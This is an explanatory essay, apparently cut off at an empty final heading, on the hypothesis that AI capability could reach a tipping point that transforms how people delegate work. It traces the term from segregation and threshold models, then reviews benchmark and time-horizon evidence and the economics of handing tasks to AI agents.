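# The Tipping Point Hypothesis in AI Capabilities and How It Would Change Human Interaction with Technology

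## What the tipping point hypothesis claims

The tipping point hypothesis is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could reach a level of ability beyond which people's relationship with technology changes quickly, fundamentally, and in a way that is hard to undo. People would go from using AI as one more tool to handing whole pieces of work to AI systems, which would in turn drive the change further.

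The hypothesis has no founding text. Its parts come from separate lines of work on how AI abilities grow, how technologies spread, whether AI could speed up its own development, and what happens to human skill when a machine takes over a task. The phrase "tipping point" had a fairly exact meaning in sociology before everyday use blurred it.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "tipping point" was originally literal. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* cites an 1894 California newspaper that described strikers lifting a car "almost to the tipping point", the angle at which it would fall over.

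The figurative sense became common in the United States in the late 1950s, in discussions of race and housing. In Scientific American's *Metropolitan Segregation* (1957), the political scientist Morton Grodzins described white residents who would accept a few Black neighbours but began to leave once the Black share of a neighbourhood or apartment building passed a critical level. He called this level the "tip point" and said it varied from place to place. Education and community organising could raise it but had not yet prevented eventual tipping. The change rarely stopped or reversed. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan, studying Chicago between 1940 and 1950, found no mixed neighbourhood in which the shift from white to Black occupancy had halted.

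In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) described a mechanism for tipping. Each household has its own limit on the minority share it will accept. When the least tolerant household leaves and a minority household moves in, the minority share rises for everyone who stays, which may pass the next household's limit and lead it to leave too. If most residents tolerate a 20% minority share, the neighbourhood will tend to tip at a quite different figure. Expectations can also contribute, because people who expect a neighbourhood to tip may leave early and so help to bring it about. Schelling recounts that in a neighbourhood of about 700 houses, the sale of the third house to a Black family convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. A year later the count was 40 houses, and two years after that it was more than half.

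Later data partly support the idea. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein examined US census data from 1970 to 2000 and found tipping-like behaviour in most cities, at minority shares between 5% and 20%. William Easterly, as City Observatory recounts, then asked whether neighbourhoods went on to almost complete turnover, as Schelling's model predicted. His answer limited the earlier finding, because a sudden change of pace at some level is easier to find than a full shift from one state to another.

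### Granovetter's riot

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter generalised the mechanism to any choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but the riot would end with one participant because everyone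 else needs at least two rioters before joining.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first level where F(r) = r. In the original crowd that happens only when everyone has joined. In the altered crowd it happens at one person, because one person is exactly the number whose threshold is 1 or lower.

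The average threshold is 49.5 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other. Nearly identical populations can therefore end in opposite states, and Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from the outcome. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter lists the spread of innovations first among further applications, and the warning also applies to AI. Two professions with the same tools and almost the same attitudes could end up with near-universal use in one and almost none in the other, and a survey of average willingness would not predict which outcome to expect.

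Real crowds are probably less sensitive to such small differences. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome depend less on them, and so make it more predictable. In the example, one person who joins on a whim is enough to bridge the gap.

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized the idea in *The Tipping Point* (2000), using examples such as fashion trends and falling crime. Scientific use of the term then grew exponentially, especially in climate science and ecology, according to *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani et al., 2016). One of the paper's examples is the Veluwemeer, a shallow Dutch lake. Nutrients flowing into the lake slowly clouded the water until plants on the lake bed lacked light. As the plants died, the water grew cloudier, which killed more plants. In the late 1960s the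 lake turned murky, and it proved very hard to restore. The paper proposes using the term for any case where a self-reinforcing feedback drives accelerating change that brings a system to a new state.

### Five notions that are easy to confuse

A *milestone* is an achievement on a particular date that shows how far a technology has come, such as when IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A milestone need not change much afterward, and people still play chess despite Deep Blue's win.

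A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which something first becomes possible or worthwhile. Machine translation crosses one when a business can send the output to customers without paying a translator to check it. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick has described AI's progress in terms of such thresholds. Crossing one may matter a great deal to a business without causing any further change.

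A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured quantity far above what its earlier trend predicted. A threshold can exist without one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) This technique begins to beat plain prompting only once models are large enough, so there was a definite point at which it became worth using, even though overall performance with it improves smoothly as models grow.

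For this hypothesis, a *tipping point* is a level at which a small further change sets off a self-sustaining shift to a different state that is hard to reverse. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature across disciplines, names three essential properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence. If any of these is weak or absent, the review calls the change an important transition rather than a tipping point.

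The tipping point hypothesis requires a strong feedback loop. The strength of a loop is its gain, g, the amount of new change that one unit of change produces on its way round the loop. If g is 0.9, a push of one unit produces 0.9 units more, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the total levels off at ten units. The loop has multiplied the original change tenfold without reaching a tipping point. If g is 1.1, each round adds more than the round before, and growth continues until something else stops it. Evidence that AI use encourages more AI use, or that AI helps to build better AI, is therefore not enough to establish the hypothesis unless the loop is strong enough to keep itself going.

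Persistence means that a system does not return to its earlier state by itself when the original pressure eases. To clear a murky lake, people usually have to cut nutrients far below the level at which it became murky. Abrams and colleagues treat persistence as a matter of degree. Their examples range from ice sheets, which would take millennia to regrow, to a messaging platform, which users could leave if they coordinated.

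A *singularity* is a far larger claim than a tipping point. *What is the technological singularity?* (Mucci, 2024), an IBM explainer, defines it as a theoretical scenario in which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible and changes civilisation unpredictably. The usual argument for it, made by I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, is that machines cleverer than people would design even cleverer machines. Definitions vary, as *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) acknowledges, and critics object to the implication that some quantity approaches infinity. Because the term is so loosely defined, it is hard to check claims that the singularity has arrived, such as those by Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. A tipping point requires nothing so extreme, since there is a limit to how murky the lake can get even in its new state.

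Some scholars doubt that the tipping point is a useful concept. ECAEF's *Scenarios for AI adoption* cites the economist Hal Varian, who cautions against mistaking acceleration for a tipping point, and the historian Joel Mokyr, who emphasises that most new technologies spread gradually. Mokyr allows for a point of no return but argues that it does not arrive suddenly or lead to a new equilibrium. In climate research, *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that the phrase oversimplifies complex natural and human systems and conveys urgency without providing a useful basis for action.

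Abrams and colleagues accept part of that complaint. A threshold is seldom a fixed value of a single variable. For electric cars, it depends on the price difference, the density of chargers, battery range, whether neighbours drive them, public incentives and the price of petrol, and strength in some of these can offset weakness in others. The same should hold for AI. A model with a given ability might tip an industry where it is cheap and the law is permissive, but leave the same industry unchanged elsewhere. "The level" in the hypothesis is shorthand for a boundary that moves with such conditions.

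### Three levels of transformative AI

Researchers had settled on the word "transformative" for AI with very large social effects well before the current systems appeared. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found the existing definitions vague and proposed a common core based on practically irreversible change. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it, given the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it has occurred. Electricity is one of their examples, since trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. They then distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is.

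| Level | Potential effect | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change of that breadth, extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

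Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that AI could have effects at any of these levels without reaching human-level intelligence. This helps the tipping point hypothesis in one respect, because a threshold could then lie well short of human-level intelligence. They think that wider use of the surveillance technology that existed when they wrote could irreversibly change policing and privacy, even without further technical advances.

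The levels, however, classify effects without specifying the mechanism that produced them. Electricity counts as transformative whether it arrived through a sudden, self-sustaining shift or through decades of wiring one street after another. Proof that AI is transformative would therefore settle whether its effects can be reversed, but not whether a tipping point produced them.

### The five claims

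The hypothesis becomes testable once it is split into five claims:

1. AI capability keeps rising, and passes through levels that matter.
2. At some level, handing work over to AI beats doing it.
3. Crossing that level sets off a feedback that sustains itself, in the uptake of AI or in AI research.
4. People's relation to technology then differs in kind.
5. The change is hard to undo.

Evidence on rising capability comes mostly from benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models, the trained programs that power chatbots and similar products. Once all models score close to full marks on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to compare them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number to allow comparison over longer periods, although its points have no everyday meaning.

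A *time horizon* is closer to ordinary work. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take such a person four hours. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the time horizon is a limit on what a model can do, some way beyond what people can rely on it to do.

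The claim about handing work over mainly concerns *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using software and other tools. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph still directs each step of the larger job, while an agent told to repair a faulty program can read the files, change the code, run the tests and report back. *Delegation* means handing over a whole task in this way and judging the result.

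The feedback could come from adoption or from research. In adoption, each new user may make AI cheaper, more useful or harder for others to refuse, and Granovetter's model of crowd behavior is a natural fit. In research, AI systems may help build better AI systems, which then help more. This second loop doesn't depend on widespread adoption and could in principle run inside a few companies.

Some of these claims can be false even if others are true. If capability rises and delegation is worthwhile but no feedback sustains itself, AI spreads as earlier technologies did, one user and one firm at a time. If feedback does sustain itself but people can still go back, the result resembles a fashion more than a tipping point. Even if the change is irreversible, people might use AI much as they use other software, only more.

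*The enrichment paradox* (2026) combines several of these claims in a simulation. It models a society with AI capability set at values from 0.50 to 0.99 and tracks how much competence people keep without AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human competence stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.162 when AI capability reaches 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. The drop is steepest near 0.85, where each additional 0.01 of AI capability lowers human competence by about 0.12. In the model, then, a smooth rise in AI ability can produce a collapse in human ability. The figures depend on assumptions, including that AI can perform about 70% of the cognitive tasks in professional work and that people feel moderate pressure to adopt what their peers adopt. Observation would be needed to show whether real workplaces behave like the simulated ones.

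## Whether AI capabilities jump or climb steadily

The first claim is that AI capability keeps rising and passes important thresholds. Few researchers now dispute the rise, but they disagree about whether it is steady or comes in jumps. A steady rise gives people some warning of what comes next, while a jump could take AI past one of these thresholds from one model to the next.

### The case for jumps

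*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes the case for jumps. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the site accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The argument starts with nuclear fission, where adding a little more uranium can make each fission trigger more than one other on average, so the chain reaction runs away. The physics is the same on both sides of that threshold, so a smooth increase can have an abrupt effect.

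The second step compares AI development with human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra engineering module that would explain how they reached the Moon. The main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. They grew gradually, yet a vast gap opened between what the two species could do, in a short time by evolutionary standards. A larger version of much the same AI might open a similar gap.

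This comparison makes a threshold plausible but, as the site notes, gives little idea where it lies. Nobody knows whether language, abstract thought or some mixture of changes made the difference in humans. Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees also opened long after human brains had reached their modern size, as people accumulated knowledge over thousands of years. AI models have already grown far more than fourfold. By the site's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That amounts to about five quadruplings, and none produced a gap between models as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

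The more useful part of the argument is that several abilities may each have had to be good enough before the combination worked, and that AI may still lack one or two of them. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests the missing abilities could be long-term memory and continuous learning.

Suppose a job needs five abilities and fails if any one of them fails. Four of them work 95% of the time, but the fifth, memory, works only 20% of the time, so the job succeeds about 16% of the time. If memory also reaches 95%, the job succeeds about 77% of the time. The average score across the five abilities rises only from 80% to 95%, so anyone who watched the average would be surprised by how much the job's success rate jumped.

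In this example, success at the job rises in proportion to the weakest ability, memory, so it jumps only if memory does. If memory improves a little with each model over five years, success at the job will also improve gradually. Success would jump if a single invention fixed memory in one release, and past progress in other abilities doesn't rule that out.

### The case for continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the opposite assumption, "approximate continuity". Under this assumption, general AI capability will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The assumption is based on AI progress so far, which does not appear to have made such jumps. The plan therefore covers abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leaves more powerful ones to later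 work.

Much of the plan depends on this assumption. The researchers want to test safety methods on each generation of models and fix what fails before the next one arrives. They accept that a single jump from chatbots to AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem they had not foreseen.

Progress that is continuous in this sense can still be fast, because continuity relates capability to inputs, not to time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, the inputs could grow very quickly, and the DeepMind researchers consider such a runaway loop plausible. Several years of progress might then happen in a few months without any discontinuity, though an outside observer could find it hard to tell this from a jump.

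### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers have disagreed about whether the abilities of language models jump. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones, often abruptly. Abrupt jumps were worrying because tests on small models would give little warning of what a larger model could do. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring method could create the apparent jumps.

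Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and the scorer gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will produce a fully correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A graph of fully correct answers would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per digit had been improving all along.

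The reply explained many of the jumps but not all of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the dispute and said only that such discontinuities "may partly reflect" the choice of scoring. The reply also has a practical weakness, because all-or-nothing scoring often matches what a user experiences. Someone who needs the total on an invoice has no use for nine correct digits out of ten. A model can therefore improve steadily and still become useful for a task suddenly.

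### Rising tides in ordinary work

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested whether AI progress on ordinary work looks more like a "crashing wave" or a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks, then do the same on longer ones. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on short and long tasks alike.

The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They kept tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and wrote 12,078 examples of 6,648 such tasks. Five models out of a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

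Success rates fell only slightly as tasks grew longer. A tenfold increase in task length lowered a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Newer models outperformed older ones by roughly the same amount at every length, so the gains over time were broad. By contrast, larger models had most of their advantage over smaller ones from the same period on short tasks.

The gains also came quickly. In mid-2024 the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. In their first version of March 2026, which drew on about 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues had instead reported that success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to about 65% over the same period. The later version shows the same pattern with far more data.

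The models were not yet highly reliable. During the study, the longest tasks they could complete with an 80% success rate never exceeded about five minutes. Success rates varied by occupation, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. If the pace of improvement continued, success rates on most of the tasks would reach between 88% and 97% by 2030, though the researchers describe this projection as an upper bound.

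The study tested only how well chatbots answer well-prepared requests, which limits its relevance to the tipping point hypothesis. Each task came with all the information needed, and the models answered in at most 700 words. They didn't open files, use software or go back to a colleague with questions. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about agents, which have to carry out a long series of steps without going wrong. The newest models it tested are from 2025.

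### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has produced much steeper curves. Its graph of time horizons has had an unusual influence on how people think about AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

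METR gives software tasks to skilled people, times them, and uses the typical time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Models then attempt the same tasks by themselves, and a program scores the result. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, METR's original method fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

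Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the model's chance of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. If β were 0.6, for example, a model with a horizon of ten hours at 50% success would have a horizon of about two hours at 80%.

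Tasks soon become too easy for better models, so METR has to keep adding longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Before that, METR based its estimates for the best models on very few tasks.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check. They found time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with a best of about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

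The results were weaker on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result. A likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Developers can apply it easily where a computer can check the answer, but much less easily to tasks like choosing a research direction. However, Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks.

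METR's curves look more like crashing waves. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's earlier data, success fell about four times as steeply with task length as it did in their own data. If a task became ten times longer, a 60% success rate would fall to about 34% on METR's slope and about 53% on theirs. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the difference, and errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain it. They think the kind of work is a more likely cause, since METR's software tasks have fairly definite answers. The number of dependent steps may also matter, because one wrong step can ruin a program, while a mediocre paragraph in a memo leaves the rest usable. METR's steeper curve is probably the better guide for agents.

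### How far to trust the graph

The trend has held up well under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which cannot be tested with the public data.

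Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models to examine what a doubling of the time horizon means. They dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much easier advance for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A jump in the horizon within the 2-to-30-minute range could come from a small improvement in the model. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, but they dispute the idea that each step along it is equally large.

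In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a broader criticism, comparing projections from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. His reconstruction from index scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The gap also widened between June and October.

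Some of this gap comes from Naam's method. He converted his 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so METR did not measure it. METR's own 27-hour figure is for 50% success, and its 80% figure would be much lower. Critics have also told Naam that Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, may be well ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even a much smaller gap would matter, though, because real work is messier than work that a program can mark, and METR's results on judgment support the same conclusion. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any given three days of office work.

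### A change of pace

Progress can also speed up without jumping. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of the measures it examined, starting around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not speed up, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare. The three measures that showed faster progress focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not be general.

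The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept climbing. Epoch's figures show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is roughly four months of progress at the earlier pace, which is a good release but hardly a break with the past. Progress may be quickening all the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports, puts the company's gains on the index since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.)

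### Whether any scale has equal units

A more basic objection to all of these findings is that no measure of AI capability is known to have units that each represent the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Without such a scale, one can't say that progress jumped or accelerated.

The index shows the problem. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

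score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Under this formula, a rise from 50% to 75% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 75% to 90%. That equivalence follows from the choice of curve and is not a finding about the models. Another curve that fitted the scores about equally well could space the same models differently.

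Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are real units, but whether they show a jump still depends on how growth is counted. METR's earlier figures gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. In minutes, that one update added more than all previous AI progress combined, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, an ordinary step or slightly more. People also take vastly longer on problems they find harder, so some of the exponential growth may reflect how human working time increases with difficulty rather than how AI improves.

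The two versions of the MIT study show the same problem on a small scale. Between the first version and the second, the estimated doubling time for task length fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, which looks like faster progress, but the estimated yearly gain in success rates went from 8–11 percentage points to 7.9–10, which looks very slightly slower. When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure success rates.

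Even the acceleration of 2024 is open to doubt on these grounds. Both the index and the time horizon combine easier tests with harder ones that were introduced later or mainly affect the results of later models. If the harder tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up once those tests determine most of the score. Agreement between the two measures is then weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears, because both may show one for the same reason.

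Some measurements are unaffected by this objection. Changing the scale does not change the order of the models or the dates of their results. Within about a week of Claude Fable 5.2's record, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, so whatever the size of that advance, it gave no developer a long lead among public models. Success rates on specified tasks can also show a climb without an index, such as the rise from 60% to more than 70%, over about 15 months, on work that takes an hour and a half.

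Capability thresholds also remain meaningful, because whether a translation still needs a human check does not depend on how the models are numbered. These thresholds matter more to the tipping point hypothesis than the shape of the curve does, because the hypothesis's first claim requires only that AI reaches levels that matter, and it can reach them through a steady climb. The evidence so far favours a fast and fairly continuous climb in general ability, with the steepest gains where a computer can check the answer, but it does not rule out a missing ability appearing suddenly.

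## When AI becomes good enough to be handed the work

A technology can improve steadily and still cause a sudden change in what people do with it. Ethan Mollick made this argument in *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. His main example is the digital camera, which remained a niche product until its resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, then took over the market within a couple of years. Resolution had been improving all along, but most buyers had no reason to switch until a digital camera could replace their old one.

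Mollick had just seen a similar switch in his own work. He wanted to graph the figures in an old PDF, a job that OpenAI's GPT-4 had botched earlier that year. Two newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did it almost flawlessly, and he decided to use AI for such jobs from then on. He still planned to check the results, at least until he became less careful.

Unlike a camera, AI needs supervision. Someone who hands it work has to explain the job, check the result, and sometimes do the work anyway. Whether AI is good enough therefore depends on more than how often it succeeds.

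### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task takes a person time T. Instructing an AI takes time i, checking its answer takes time c, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task after all. Delegating then takes, on average,

i + c + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T when

p > (i + c) / T.

If a task takes a person 60 minutes, and instructing the AI and checking its work take 30 minutes together, delegation saves time on average once the AI succeeds more than 50% of the time. At a 40% success rate, delegating takes an average of 66 minutes, six more than doing the task without AI. At 60% it takes 54 minutes, and at 90% it takes 36.

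A model that often fails can therefore still be worth using. If a ten-hour task needs only an hour of instructing and checking, a success rate just above 10% is enough. But if instructing and checking take 55 minutes of a one-hour task, the AI has to succeed about 92% of the time. If they take longer than the task itself, using the AI loses time even if it always succeeds.

A product can also cross the threshold without a more capable model, by making the work easier to hand over. In One Useful Thing, Mollick compared two tools that let a model write and run small programs. OpenAI's Code Interpreter had more features, but he preferred Anthropic's Artifacts because it was faster and easier to use.

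The formula assumes that the person catches every failure. If one failure in ten goes unnoticed and takes ten hours to fix, the average failure in the one-hour example takes up 114 minutes instead of 60, and the required success rate rises from 50% to about 74%. A model that is good enough for planning a holiday may therefore not be good enough for drafting a contract, where a missed mistake can take longer to fix.

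AI can also do part of the checking. In Mollick's projects with Claude Fable 5.2, described in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), AI critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes. They did not assess whether the work was appealing, repetitive or too long, so he had to judge that himself.

### How small gains flip the decision

Most delegated work has many steps, and small gains at each step compound, as they did with the ten-digit answers. Suppose the one-hour task has 20 steps that must all go right, and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance of success is then the reliability per step raised to the 20th power.

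| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Average time if delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 83 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | 68 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 41 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 31 minutes |

Going from 90% to 95% triples the success rate, but the user should still do the work by hand until the figure reaches about 96.6%. A user who tried the tool at 95% would be right to give up on it then, but one or two model releases later it would be worth using.

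Real errors are seldom independent. A model may handle one kind of task well and misunderstand another from the start. Suppose each task takes 20 steps, and the model is 99% reliable per step on half of the tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model completes 48% of the tasks, compared with 36% if it were 95% reliable on all of them. A user who learns to tell the two kinds apart can delegate the first kind, which succeeds 82% of the time, and do the second themselves. Uneven ability therefore makes delegation practical earlier for some tasks and later for others.

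Self-correction matters more, because an agent that runs its own tests may notice a mistake and repair it before handing over the result. If an agent makes an error at 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of them, its effective reliability is 99% per step. Its chance of completing a 20-step task then rises from 36% to 82%, even though it makes mistakes just as often. This is probably one reason people began delegating programming early, since an agent can run the code and see whether it works.

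### Chains of tasks

Steps also affect each other through the checks between them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can give each step to a person, give it to AI and have a person check the result, or let the AI pass its output straight to the next AI step. A run of AI steps with one human check at the end is a *chain*. For example, a data scientist might define a business question and have AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, then check only the report before presenting it.

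In the model, the worker repeats a failed attempt until it succeeds. The expected human time for a chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the last step, and each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. For a single step this gives the same threshold as before, because t/q is less than T when q is greater than t/T.

A longer chain of AI steps needs fewer checks but is more likely to fail. It can therefore make sense to give AI a step that, taken on its own, a person would do better, because stopping for the person would add another check.

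The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a person can either do a step in five minutes or spend one minute instructing an AI and checking its work. The AI always succeeds at ten of the steps but succeeds at the other ten only 10% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best arrangement takes 60 minutes of human time, because each easy step needs its own check. If the easy steps all come first, the AI can do them in one chain that takes a minute to instruct and check, and the whole job takes 51 minutes. If the AI's success rate on the hard steps then rose to 99%, a single chain could do the entire job with about 1.1 minutes of human time.

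That last figure is too optimistic for most workplaces. In the model, checking the end of a long chain is no harder than checking its last step alone, but a careful reader of a report would also want to know where the data came from. Longer checks would make long chains less attractive and delay the switch to them.

Demirer and colleagues also work through an example of a job with a short, skilled step that AI finds hard and a long, simpler step that it finds easy. They measure AI quality on a scale up to 1. Below 0.25, the firm does best without AI, at a cost of 18 units. Between 0.25 and 0.77, it uses AI for the simpler step, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it puts both steps into one chain under a less skilled worker. By 0.90, the cost has fallen to about 4.2, a bigger saving than over the entire range from 0.25 to 0.77.

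In this example, who does the work changes abruptly at 0.77, even though the cost never jumps. The firm needs a skilled worker just below that value and doesn't need one just above it.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in real work by combining the O*NET catalogue of job tasks with data on how people used Anthropic's models. Steps done by AI tended to be adjacent. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did a smaller share of the steps where the suitable ones were scattered. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. These results fit the paper's model, though a GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and the usage data date from 2025. None of these results tests whether firms reorganise abruptly at a particular level of AI quality.

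Tasks can also be linked when doing one teaches a worker something that speeds up another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* presents the economist Philip Trammell's argument that automating the second half of a job should matter much more than automating the first. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it, and AI takes over the writing. People debug their own code faster because they know how it works. If debugging unfamiliar code takes twice as long, the programmer now spends eight hours debugging and saves no time. Once AI can debug too, the programmer saves all eight hours.

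According to Trammell, a study by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin found much the same effect. If this effect is common, weak productivity gains today are poor evidence of what will happen when AI can do the rest of the job. They also don't show that AI is close to doing it.

### Competence and coordination

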